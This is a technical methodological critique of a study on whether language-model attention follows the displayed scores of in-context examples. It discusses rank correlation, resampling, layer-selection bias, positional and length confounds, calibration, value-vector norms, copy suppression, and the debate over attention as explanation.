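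Tied scores cause a smaller problem. The formula with Σd² is exact only when there are no ties. When there are, the researcher gives tied attempts the average of their ranks and calculates the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks. Ties also lower the maximum possible ρ. If one attempt in eight is correct, the seven wrong ones share rank 4, and ρ cannot exceed 0.58 even when the correct attempt gets the most attention. The Σd² formula would give 0.67. With four correct and four wrong, the maximum is 0.87. If all eight attempts have the same score, ρ is undefined and the researcher leaves the prompt out of the analysis.

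This may matter on GSM8K, where Kaneko and Baldwin use exact match, and on the two harmful-text tasks, where a judge model decides whether an attempt succeeded. An attempt tested only once would score 0 or 1 on any of these tasks. The sample prompt in their paper has scores of 61 and 78, which suggests that they averaged the results of several tests. A study with binary scores should report how many prompts it dropped and how many correct attempts the remaining prompts contained.

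### Combining many prompts

Averaging ρ over prompts removes most of the noise. With 100 independent prompts and no relation between attention and example quality, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.38/√100, or about 0.04. A mean of 0.31 is about eight standard deviations from zero, and even a mean of 0.10 would reach p < 0.01. With enough prompts, almost any consistent tendency becomes statistically significant, so the size of the mean matters more than its p-value.

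A mean ρ of 0.31 could come from a weak tendency in every prompt, or from a strong one in a third of them and none in the rest, so the spread across prompts is also informative. Even if the tendency were the same in every prompt, noise would make ρ negative in roughly a fifth of them.

A study could also average the attention at each score rank across prompts and then correlate those averages with rank. This usually gives a much higher figure than calculating the correlation within each prompt and averaging the results. Suppose each prompt contains eight attempts ordered from lowest to highest score, and the average attention rises by 0.001 from each attempt to the next, while random variation within a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.007. The ordinary correlation between attention and rank within a prompt is then about 0.31. Averaging the attention at each rank over 100 prompts shrinks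 the random variation tenfold and raises the correlation to about 0.96. Both figures are correct, but only the first describes how closely attention follows the score in a given prompt.

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) found the same kind of gap when comparing automatic and human ratings of summaries. For ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, the correlation was around 0.6 when each summarisation system's ratings were first averaged over all inputs, and around 0.3 when a correlation was calculated for each input and then averaged.

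A third method pools the attempts from all prompts into one list. This mixes differences within prompts with differences between them, and can reverse the sign of ρ. Suppose one input is easy, and its attempts score 80, 85 and 90 with attention masses of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07. Another is hard, and its attempts score 20, 30 and 40 with masses of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, perhaps because the prompt has a larger attention sink. Attention falls as the score rises in both prompts, so ρ is −1 in each, but it is +0.54 over the six pooled attempts.

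This can happen in real data too. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), a study of language models in several African languages, correlated properties of the models' internal vectors with an outcome measure. One property had a pooled correlation of 0.296, which fell to 0.061 after the researchers controlled for language. With the same control, another property's correlation went from −0.009 to −0.127, so pooling had hidden a relation.

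Kaneko and Baldwin calculated the correlation for log-probability changes across the eight outputs of each prompt, which avoids this problem. They are less clear about attention. They define each attempt's attention as a mean over all layers and heads, which implies one correlation with the mean. But they describe the "Avg" column of their results as an average across layers and heads, which could also mean they calculated many correlations and averaged them.

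Judging by their figures, they may have used both methods. The average attention correlation over the five models is 0.34 in the main results, but 0.41 to 0.45 for the numeric formats on DROP. For log-probability changes, the main results on DROP average 0.60, which is within the 0.58 to 0.63 of the format comparison and close to the average of 0.58 over all four tasks. Attention may follow the score more closely on DROP than on the other tasks. Or the main results may average the correlations of separate heads and layers, which would give lower figures because only averaging the attention first cancels out the noise in single heads.

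### Resampling whole prompts

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the mean correlation. The researcher draws 100 prompts with replacement from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the mean. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the means from 10,000 repetitions. Each draw has to take a whole prompt, with all its attempts and any repeated runs.

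*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that drawing correlated rows one at a time understates the variance. One of its results comes from 670 texts generated from 52 prompts. The judgements of individual texts were no longer available, so the paper calculates the interval as if there were only 52 observations.

The attempts in a prompt depend on one another because they compete for the same total attention and answer the same input. Treating repeated runs of a prompt as independent causes a larger error. The only prompt count that Kaneko and Baldwin give is 100 prompts with five samplings each, for a comparison between in-context learning and a step of REINFORCE training. If a study of attention used this design and treated the 500 runs as independent, it would calculate a standard deviation of 0.017 for the mean correlation when attention and quality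 are unrelated. If the five runs of each prompt gave nearly the same result, the correct value would be close to 0.038, more than twice as large. Heads and layers are not separate observations either, so a prompt measured in 1,024 heads still counts as one prompt.

A confidence interval computed by resampling prompts applies only to the models and prompt formats in the study. Deutsch and colleagues tested how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the correlation measured on new inputs and new summarisation systems. For averages of per-input correlations, the intervals did so in 62 to 73 per cent of trials when they resampled only the inputs, and in 88 to 93 per cent when they also resampled the systems. In an attention study, the models, tasks and prompt templates correspond to the systems. Five models are too few to resample with much confidence, so it is better to show the result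 for each one, as Kaneko and Baldwin do.

### Selecting the best layer

The best-layer column is biased upward, as a maximum over heads is. If the layers were independent and none were related to the score, the highest correlation would average about 2.1 standard deviations above zero with 32 layers and 2.4 with 80.

| Prompts | Standard deviation of the mean | Expected highest of 32 layers | Expected highest of 80 layers |
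|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Neighbouring layers share much of the residual stream, so the real bias is probably smaller. With 100 prompts or more, selection could not produce correlations of 0.46 to 0.71 from noise, though it could inflate them slightly. With ten prompts, selection could account for a good part of the smaller correlations. Kaneko and Baldwin don't say how many prompts they used for this measurement, so we can't tell how large the bias is.

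Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, shows how much selecting the best of many heads can inflate a correlation. He compared how much demographic groups differ in real surveys with how much their representations differ inside Mistral-7B. For groups defined by age and political party, the best head reached a correlation of 0.74. When he selected the head on one part of the data and measured it on another, the correlation was only 0.59 to 0.63. When he randomly permuted the group labels, the 95th percentile of the best correlation among 1,024 heads was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group.

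Robbani's permutation test also works for attention. The researcher shuffles the recorded scores among the attempts in each prompt, using the same shuffle for every layer, then calculates the mean correlation in each layer and records the highest. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of these maxima that equal or exceed the maximum from the unshuffled scores. The shuffling happens only in the analysis, whereas in Kaneko and Baldwin's shuffled-score control the model receives the wrong scores in its prompt. The test cannot rule out that a trend in attention along the prompt causes the correlation.

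A permutation test shows whether the best layer beats chance but does not correct the size of its correlation. To correct the size, the researcher has to select the layer on half of the inputs and measure its correlation on the held-out half. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of attention heads that copy names, applied a strict version of this rule by fixing its set of heads before measuring any effect and using different names and sentence templates for the final measurement. When splitting the inputs, the researcher should also keep all runs of an input in the same half, or the held-out prompts will repeat some of the noise that influenced the selection.

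Repeating the division many times also shows whether the choice of layer is stable. Across 200 random divisions, Robbani found that one head ranked first 87 times for groups defined by religion and party, while the top head for race and religion was close to random. If the top layer varies but always falls among a few neighbouring layers, the study should report the average correlation over those layers instead of naming one.

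## Ruling out position, length and similarity

Attention can correlate with displayed scores even if the scores have no effect on the model, because something else that attracts attention may rise with the score. Kaneko and Baldwin order the attempts in their prompts so that higher-scoring ones come later, and the attempts' length and wording may also vary with score.

### Ascending order

When eight attempts are listed in ascending order of score, each attempt's rank equals its position. The next table gives invented attention masses for two models in which attention depends only on position. The first has recency bias, meaning it attends more to later tokens whatever their content. The second attends more to both ends of the list.

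| Position and rank by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency bias | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Both ends favoured | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.33 |

Recency bias alone gives the highest possible correlation. The U-shaped pattern gives 0.33, within the range of 0.29 to 0.43 that Kaneko and Baldwin report for attention averaged over layers and heads. A model can produce a correlation of this size by favouring the end of the list only slightly more than the beginning.

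U-shaped attention is common in older models. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave the model Vicuna-7B a question with 20 documents and averaged attention over all layers and heads. Documents near the beginning and end received the most attention, even when the documents were in random order. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in ten models. It disappeared when they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so it seems to depend on clear boundaries between the documents. Neither study measured attention to scored attempts, and we don't know what pattern Kaneko and Baldwin's models would show if position were the only influence.

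### Shuffling the scores

As a control, Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the score labels and kept the examples fixed. The correlation between score and log-probability change fell from 0.44–0.74 with the correct scores to between −0.03 and 0.04. They conclude that the displayed numbers cause the effect, not the inherent quality of the attempts. They used the same control on a set of heads whose dot product q·k at the score token correlated with the score at above 0.6. This correlation fell to 0.03 on average, which they take as evidence that the heads track scores and not positions. They report no such control for the attention correlations of 0.29 to 0.43.

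After shuffling, each attempt has a displayed score and an original one, and Kaneko and Baldwin don't clearly say which they used to calculate the correlations. They also don't clearly say whether they left the attempts in place or sorted them again by their new scores. We can work out the correlations each design would produce if attention depended on only one property. Predicted correlations of zero are averages over many shuffles.

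| Attention depends only on | In place: ρ with displayed score | In place: ρ with original score | Re-sorted: ρ with displayed score | Re-sorted: ρ with original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Real quality | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same predictions apply to log-probability changes. "Keeping examples fixed" suggests that the attempts stayed in place. If Kaneko and Baldwin used the original scores, their result supports their conclusion, since position or real quality would have kept the correlation high. If they used the displayed scores, the result supports the opposite conclusion, because a model that responds to the displayed numbers should also respond to wrong ones, and the correlation should have stayed high.

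Their conclusion only makes sense if they used the original scores, so perhaps they did, but the description of the experiment fits the displayed scores at least as well. This uncertainty matters just as much for the selected heads, because a head that responds to the number at the score token should still correlate with that number after shuffling.

If they re-sorted the attempts, a near-zero correlation with the original scores would rule out real quality but not position. A near-zero correlation with the displayed scores would rule out the displayed score and position, leaving real quality as the only candidate of the three.

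A study can avoid this problem by leaving the attempts in place and reporting attention's correlations with both displayed score and position. If attention depended equally on these two and on nothing else, both correlations would be about 0.7. If both were near zero, the model might respond to scores only when they are consistent with the attempts or appear in order.

### Removing the scores

Kaneko and Baldwin also ran a control with no scores in the prompt. It is easier to interpret because the correlation can only use the attempts' measured scores. They ran it on DROP as part of their comparison of score formats, which averages over the five models.

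| Prompt | Score and attention | Score and log-probability change | Gain in F1 after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five formats with scores | 0.36–0.45 | 0.52–0.63 | 0.14–0.19 |
| No scores | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Kaneko and Baldwin don't say whether they kept the attempts in ascending order in this control. They plausibly did, because they follow the format of Yang and colleagues, who kept the ascending order when they hid the scores. If they did, each attempt had the same position, text and real quality as before, yet the correlation nearly disappeared, which is strong evidence against position and content as causes. If the order was random, the control is evidence against real quality and wording but does not test position.

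Even with the order unchanged, removing the scores could have weakened a positional bias as well as removing information. The score lines help to separate the attempts, and Yi and colleagues' positional pattern disappeared when they removed the boundaries between documents. This effect is probably small if the label "text:" still introduced each attempt, but a study could avoid it by printing the same number on every score line.

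Position could also have influenced attention despite a correlation of 0.04, because a symmetrical U-shape gives a correlation of zero and opposite trends in different models could cancel in the average. But if the order was ascending, the low correlation makes a shared trend towards the end of the list unlikely. The drop from as much as 0.45 to 0.04 is the study's best evidence that displayed scores affect attention, although it covers only one of the four tasks.

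### Regressing attention on score and position

Kaneko and Baldwin also tried to separate the causes statistically. For each head, they fitted this regression across all test prompts:

attention on attempt i = β₀ + β_r × score + β_p × position + β_s × similarity + error

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attempt and of what they call the query, without specifying which text this is. They then calculated a score dominance ratio (SDR), which compares the score's coefficient with the largest of the three:

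SDR = |β_r| ÷ max(|β_r|, |β_p|, |β_s|)

For the heads they had selected for following scores, the ratio averaged 0.79 to 0.89, depending on the model. They conclude that score matters more than position or similarity in these heads, but three problems weaken this conclusion.

Score and position are nearly collinear within each prompt, because both rise from the first attempt to the last. If their linear correlation is 0.95, the standard errors of their coefficients are 3.2 times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated. If the scores are evenly spaced, the correlation is 1 and the regression cannot separate their effects. The reported R² of 0.65 to 0.78 does not show how much each contributes, because it measures how well the three variables together predict attention.

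Pooling prompts reduces the collinearity, because the third attempt may score 30 in one prompt and 80 in another. But the estimate of β_r then relies heavily on differences between prompts. As with pooled correlations, these differences can make β_r positive even if attention is unrelated to the score within every prompt.

The ratio also compares coefficients in different units. Suppose the scores in a prompt run from 0.40 to 0.80, and that score and position each raise attention by 0.02 between the first attempt and the last. Then β_r is 0.02/0.40 = 0.05 and β_p is 0.02/7 = 0.0029, which gives an SDR of 1 if similarity has no effect. If the same scores run from 40 to 80, β_r is 0.0005 and the SDR falls to 0.18. To make the coefficients comparable, the researcher has to divide each variable by its standard deviation first. Kaneko and Baldwin don't mention this step.

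The third problem is that Kaneko and Baldwin selected heads whose dot products correlated with the score. Dot products determine the attention weights, so a large score coefficient is partly a result of the selection. Because the attempts were in ascending order of score, the same criterion also selects heads that follow position. A better test would select heads on some prompts and fit the regression on others, with the attempts in random order in both sets.

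The ratio averages only 0.27 to 0.35 across all heads. It equals 1 in every head where the score has the largest coefficient, so the share of such heads cannot exceed the average. In Llama-3 8B, where the average is 0.31, position or similarity must therefore have the largest coefficient in at least 69 per cent of heads. This figure also depends on the units, but it shows that results for the selected heads cannot rule out position as a cause of the main correlation, which Kaneko and Baldwin calculated from all heads.

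### Length, similarity and copying

The regression does not control for the length of the attempts. Kaneko and Baldwin use the mean attention weight per token, so when a head gives every attempt the same total weight, longer attempts have a lower mean. A correlation between score and length can then produce a correlation between score and attention.

Yang and colleagues list six instructions with accuracies from 58.8 to 80.2 per cent on mathematics problems. The least accurate has 18 words, and the second most accurate, "Break this down.", has three. Across the six, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and number of words is −0.31. If a head gave every instruction the same total attention, the correlation between accuracy and mean attention per word would therefore be +0.31. Six instructions from different sources cannot establish a general relation, but a correlation as large as the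 one reported for Llama-3 8B could come from length alone.

Similarity matters most when the examples are question-answer pairs. An example that resembles the test question may be more useful, and it also shares words with the question. Attention from a head that responds only to repeated words will then correlate with usefulness. Scored attempts all respond to the same input, so their similarity to it may vary less, and their similarity to the model's new output is a greater concern.

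Yang and colleagues found that when the prompt showed scores, the model proposed new instructions similar to the best earlier ones. Suppose the best attempt begins "Take a deep breath" and the model has written "Take a deep". A head that matches the current words to earlier occurrences will attend to the best attempt, where "breath" comes next. If most of the output resembles that attempt, most of the rows in the average will have more weight on it. Attention then correlates with the score because the output already resembles the best attempt, so part of the attention is an effect of the output rather than its cause.

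The best attempt can draw attention even if the scores have no influence. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work finding that models tend to generate tokens similar to those at the end of the prompt. When attempts are listed in ascending order of score, the best one is at the end. The model could therefore copy it because of its position, and the copying could then draw attention to it.

Hsieh and colleagues measured attention before the model began its answer, which excludes this kind of copying. They looked at cases where Vicuna answered wrongly with the relevant document in the middle. In 74 per cent of them, the document whose words best matched the response was among the half that received more attention. But position could still explain the result, because the first document tended to receive a lot of attention and influence the answer whether or not it was relevant.

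### Changing the prompts

Randomizing the order of the examples is the simplest remedy for positional bias. Score and position may still correlate by chance in any one prompt, but this averages out over many prompts. Researchers can remove this correlation exactly by running every prompt in both its original and reversed order. If attention depends only on position, reversing the list changes a correlation of 0.33 to −0.33, so the mean is zero.

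Changing the order can also affect a model's performance. Yi and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B Instruct, one of the models Kaneko and Baldwin used, with five documents sorted by relevance.

| Order of documents | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Most relevant first | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| Most relevant last | 44.8% | 39.4% |

The differences are small enough that random order should not prevent the model from doing the task. A study that needs ascending order for performance can still use random order when measuring attention.

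The position of the whole block of examples also matters. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an unchanged block of five examples to different places in the prompt. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this changed up to 45.5 per cent of predictions on a news-classification task. Across their tests, examples at the start of the prompt generally gave the best results, so researchers should not assume that later examples always have more influence. Researchers should keep the block in the same place in every condition.

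To control for length, a researcher can generate more attempts than needed and select eight with similar token counts. If this is impractical, a partial correlation estimates the relation between attention a and score s after removing what both share with length z:

ρ_as·z = (ρ_as − ρ_az ρ_sz) ÷ √((1 − ρ_az²)(1 − ρ_sz²))

Suppose attention has a correlation of 0.40 with score and 0.70 with length, and score has a correlation of 0.50 with length. The partial correlation between attention and score, controlling for length, is then only 0.08, so length accounts for nearly all of the original 0.40. The same formula works for similarity, but it fails for position when the attempts are in ascending order of score, because score and position then have a correlation of 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The formula works when the order is random, but it removes only a steady trend along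 the list. A regression with a separate term for each position also removes a U-shaped pattern.

To keep copying from distorting the comparison, the researcher can swap the scores of two attempts, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged and feed the model the same response after both versions. The response may resemble one attempt more than the other, but that resemblance is the same in both versions, so it cannot by itself explain a change in attention. The attention row used to predict the first generated token avoids the same problem without a fixed response, because it is computed before there is any output. This row may miss attention that matters later in a long answer, so both measurements are worth reporting.

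### Subtracting positional bias

Calibration estimates how much attention a position receives regardless of content and subtracts it. Hsieh and colleagues assume a simple additive model:

attention on a document at position k = relevance of the document + bias of position k + noise

They checked its assumptions on 100 questions with 20 documents each. If one document received more attention at one position than at another, a second document did too in 83 per cent of cases. If one document received more attention than another when both were placed at the same position, it also did so at a different position in 72 per cent of cases. Both figures would be 50 per cent by chance.

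To estimate the position bias, they placed the same dummy document at each position in turn and measured its attention. When the relevant document was in the middle, it ranked in the top three for attention in only 21 per cent of cases. After they subtracted the dummy's attention, that figure rose to 68 per cent.

For scored attempts, the dummy would be an attempt with the same text and score at every position. Suppose the eighth attempt has an attention mass of 0.050 and a dummy in its place has 0.046, while the fourth attempt has 0.020 and a dummy there has 0.012. Subtracting the dummy's mass leaves 0.004 for the eighth attempt and 0.008 for the fourth, so the fourth now ranks higher. This calibration makes it possible to analyse prompts that list attempts in ascending order, but it requires one additional run per position. The additive model is also an approximation, because the attempts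 share a fixed total of attention.

Yi and colleagues reduce the computation by estimating one positional profile per model from prompts with placeholder documents, and report that as few as 400 prompts are often enough. They take the profile from the first layer, where they argue position has the most influence relative to content. A study of scores would need a separate profile for each layer it analyses, since a correction from the first layer may be wrong for later ones.

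The benefit of calibration varies. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) used attention to select the right image from several, and correcting for fixed attention patterns raised accuracy from 42.4 to 64.4 per cent. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which an automated research system produced, corrected for position before sorting documents by attention. The correction raised accuracy by 8.7 points in one of the two models tested and made no difference in the other.

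Some calibration methods are unsuitable for this purpose. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) equalizes attention mass across equal-sized stretches of a document so that embedding models represent the whole text more evenly. If each stretch contained one attempt, every attempt would receive the same mass, so the mass could not correlate with the score.

Another approach keeps the documents in place and changes the question. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) measures attention once with the real question and once with a content-free one, then subtracts the second measurement from the first. Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues found in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) that the subtraction can remove relevant information when the content-free prompt still contains instructions,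 especially long and detailed ones. They propose controlling how much of the instructions that prompt includes.

Kaneko and Baldwin's prompts would be vulnerable to the same problem, because they end with an instruction to write a higher-scoring output. If the baseline run kept this instruction, its attention might already follow the scores, and subtracting that attention would remove the effect under study. Even without the instruction, the model could attend to the numbers themselves, so the safest baseline drops the instruction and prints the same score beside every attempt.

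## Telling attention weight from effect on the output

Attention may still rise with the displayed score after a study has ruled out position, length and similarity as explanations. Even then, an example with a large weight can have a small effect on the answer, no effect or the opposite of the expected effect, because the effect also depends on the value vectors and on what later layers do with the head's output.

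### Long and short value vectors

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.6 and the token's value vector has a norm of 0.1, the token contributes a vector of norm 0.06. Another token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of norm 2 contributes a vector of norm 0.2, more than three times as long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product directly:

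contribution of token j = ‖α_j f(x_j)‖

Here α_j is the attention weight, x_j is the token's vector in the residual stream, and the double bars stand for the norm. The function f applies the value matrix and the output matrix, because the output matrix can also lengthen or shorten a vector before the head adds it to the stream.

They applied the measure to BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. The norm of f(x) typically varied by about 22 per cent around its mean within a head, but in one head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. They also correlated the norm with the attention weight:

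| Tokens | ρ between attention weight and norm |
|---|---|
| Marker that separates passages | −0.69 |
| Marker at the start of the text | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The separators received very large weights, but their vectors were so short that they contributed little, as we would expect of attention sinks. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

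For ordinary words, ignoring the norm adds noise to a ranking by attention but probably doesn't reverse it. Formatting is a greater concern, because every scored attempt in a prompt comes with labels, line breaks and punctuation. If current models resemble BERT here, attention weights overstate what these tokens contribute.

Kobayashi and colleagues also checked their measure independently. In a German-to-English translation model, they used attention to match each translated word to its source word, then compared the matches with a reference set. Matching by norm was more accurate than matching by weight.

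To apply the measure to a whole example, a researcher has to decide whether to add the tokens' vectors or their norms. Suppose two tokens of an example contribute (0.20, 0) and (−0.15, 0.10). Their norms add up to 0.38, but the vectors add up to (0.05, 0.10), which has a norm of only 0.11 because the two partly cancel. The norm of the summed vector is the better measure of the example's effect, since later layers receive only the sum.

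### Attention that lowers a token's probability

A norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a contribution makes an answer more or less likely. For this, the researcher needs the answer's logit, the number that the final softmax converts into a probability. Apart from a rescaling step, the model computes the logit as the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector u that belongs to the answer. Each token's direct contribution to the logit through one head is therefore:

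α_j f(x_j)·u

The next table adds a third token to the case above. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between f(x_j) and the unit vector u.

| Token | Attention weight | Norm | Weight × norm | Alignment with the answer | Contribution to the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.0 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.9 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | −0.8 | −0.24 |

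Token 1 ranks first by weight, token 3 by weight times norm, and token 2 by contribution to the answer. The three contributions add up to zero, so the head as a whole has no direct effect on this answer.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small whose contribution is mostly negative, making the tokens it attends to less likely. When the text is "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head then attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

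They used the head's matrices to calculate the effect of attending to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. In real text, the same was true in 78.2 per cent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

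*Copying Before Suppression* reports similar heads in three other models.

| Model size (parameters) | Mean attention to a repeated name | Direct effect on the name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410 million | 0.336 | −2.10 |
| 1 billion | 0.527 | −7.27 |

For each model, *Copying Before Suppression* selected the head for which replacing the output with an average most weakened the model's preference for the correct name. The largest model's head gave the repeated name little more than half as much attention as the smallest model's head did, but it lowered the name's logit more.

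Copy suppression could also produce a positive correlation between attention and score. If earlier layers begin to copy the best of eight attempts, a suppressing head will attend mainly to that attempt and make copying it less likely. Averaging attention over heads doesn't distinguish such a head from one that promotes copying. Kaneko and Baldwin found that the log-probability of an attempt rises more when its score is higher, so suppression cannot be the dominant effect in their models. But some of the heads that contribute to their attention correlation may reduce that rise.

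Attention here is also partly a consequence of the prediction. McDougall and colleagues found that the head's query matches whichever token the model is about to predict. In a simplified calculation, the best-matching key belonged to the predicted token for 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary. Researchers could therefore find high attention on an example because earlier layers had already used it.

Removing a head can also give a misleading estimate of its effect, because later parts of the model can compensate. McDougall and colleagues removed three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name to the output. Later heads that suppress such copying then had less to suppress and lowered the name's logit by less, which made up for some of the loss. Two of these suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later parts of the model.

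The logit calculation is most informative for heads near the end of the model. The GPT-2 head affected the model's accuracy mostly through its direct contribution to the output. A head in an early or middle layer may act mainly by changing what later heads and feedforward blocks compute, and the calculation doesn't measure this indirect effect.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 and 2020, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier makes its prediction from the average.

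In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of which words matter. They compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and with the change in output when they removed the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

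The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. At 0.47, the two rankings agree on 73.5 per cent of pairs. The average τ between attention and the effect of removing a word was similar, at 0.05 to 0.44, although gradients and removal generally agreed better with each other than with attention. These figures are not directly comparable with Spearman correlations, which tend to be higher. For example, the invented prompt of eight attempts has a ρ of 0.31 but a τ of 0.21.

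They also argued that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste". They found other weights that instead emphasised "was" and gave almost the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They repeated these tests on many texts and often found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01.

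Very different attention weights can give nearly the same average if the vectors being averaged are similar. Suppose three words have the one-dimensional vectors 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of 1.00, and swapping the first two weights gives 1.07. If the vectors were 1, 5 and −3, the same swap would raise the average from 1.0 to 3.8. A BiLSTM's vectors are often similar to each other, so large changes in attention may barely affect the average.

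One exception was the task of detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are strong evidence for the diagnosis, and that the prediction depends on attending to them.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so many combinations of the vectors can give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that one explanation can be valid even if others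 exist.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. The first replaces the learned weights with uniform ones to check whether the task needs attention. The second trains the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary between runs. The third gives the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, to see whether they improve its predictions. The fourth trains a complete model to match the original's predictions with different attention weights.

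| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, weights of the trained alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

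The figures are F1 scores. On two further datasets, of news articles and newsgroup posts, uniform weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that these datasets could not be used to answer the question. On all four remaining datasets, the BiLSTM's weights improved the simple network's performance, which suggests that the weights contain information about which words matter.

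Across random starting points, attention was stable on SST but varied so much for patients without diabetes that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable there. The fourth test produced models with similar predictions but different attention, though the differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace found for individual texts. Except on anemia, the alternative weights were much less useful to the simple network.

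Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore refuted the claim that the learned weights are arbitrary. They did not show that high attention on a word causes the prediction, and they advised caution about treating attention as the one faithful account of how a model reached its answer. A study claiming that attention mediates the effect of in-context examples on the output needs such an account, so their defence of attention supports it only a little.

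### Saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers would use attention to find out which inputs matter. Saliency methods estimate each input's effect on the output directly, and most of them account for the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes only one step of it.

The simplest of these methods multiplies the gradient for a token by the token's input vector. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to the token. Suppose an output equals 5a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 2. The output is five times as sensitive to a as to b, but gradient times input gives a contribution of 0.5 for a and 2 for b.

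This product fails when the output has stopped responding to an input. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, so the product is zero, even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, here 0, to the actual input. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct contribution of 1.

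A third method, occlusion, replaces a token's input vector with zeros and measures the change in the output. It needs a separate run for every token, whereas gradient times input needs one forward and one backward pass. A researcher could add up gradient times input over the tokens of each in-context example and correlate the signed total with the score. If attention correlates with the score but this total does not, the attention result is weak evidence that better examples have more influence on the answer.

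Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods also have limitations. Some give unreliable results, and removing a token creates an unusual input, which may itself change the output. They also consider the role of attention worth studying in its own right. A study of how a model processes scores can reasonably measure attention, as long as it uses something else to measure influence.

### What carries over to transformers

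The BiLSTM results do not apply directly to current language models. A BiLSTM can do well with uniform weights because it already moves information between words before its attention layer, whereas a transformer relies on attention to do so. Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that uniform weights substantially reduce performance in translation, where attention matters more than in text classification.

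The finding that many sets of weights can give the same prediction still applies to single heads. If a head's value vectors are similar, or its output has little effect on later layers, its weights can change without changing the answer. Having hundreds of heads also creates more ways for a change in one to offset a change in another. Researchers therefore cannot assume the attention they observe was necessary for the output.

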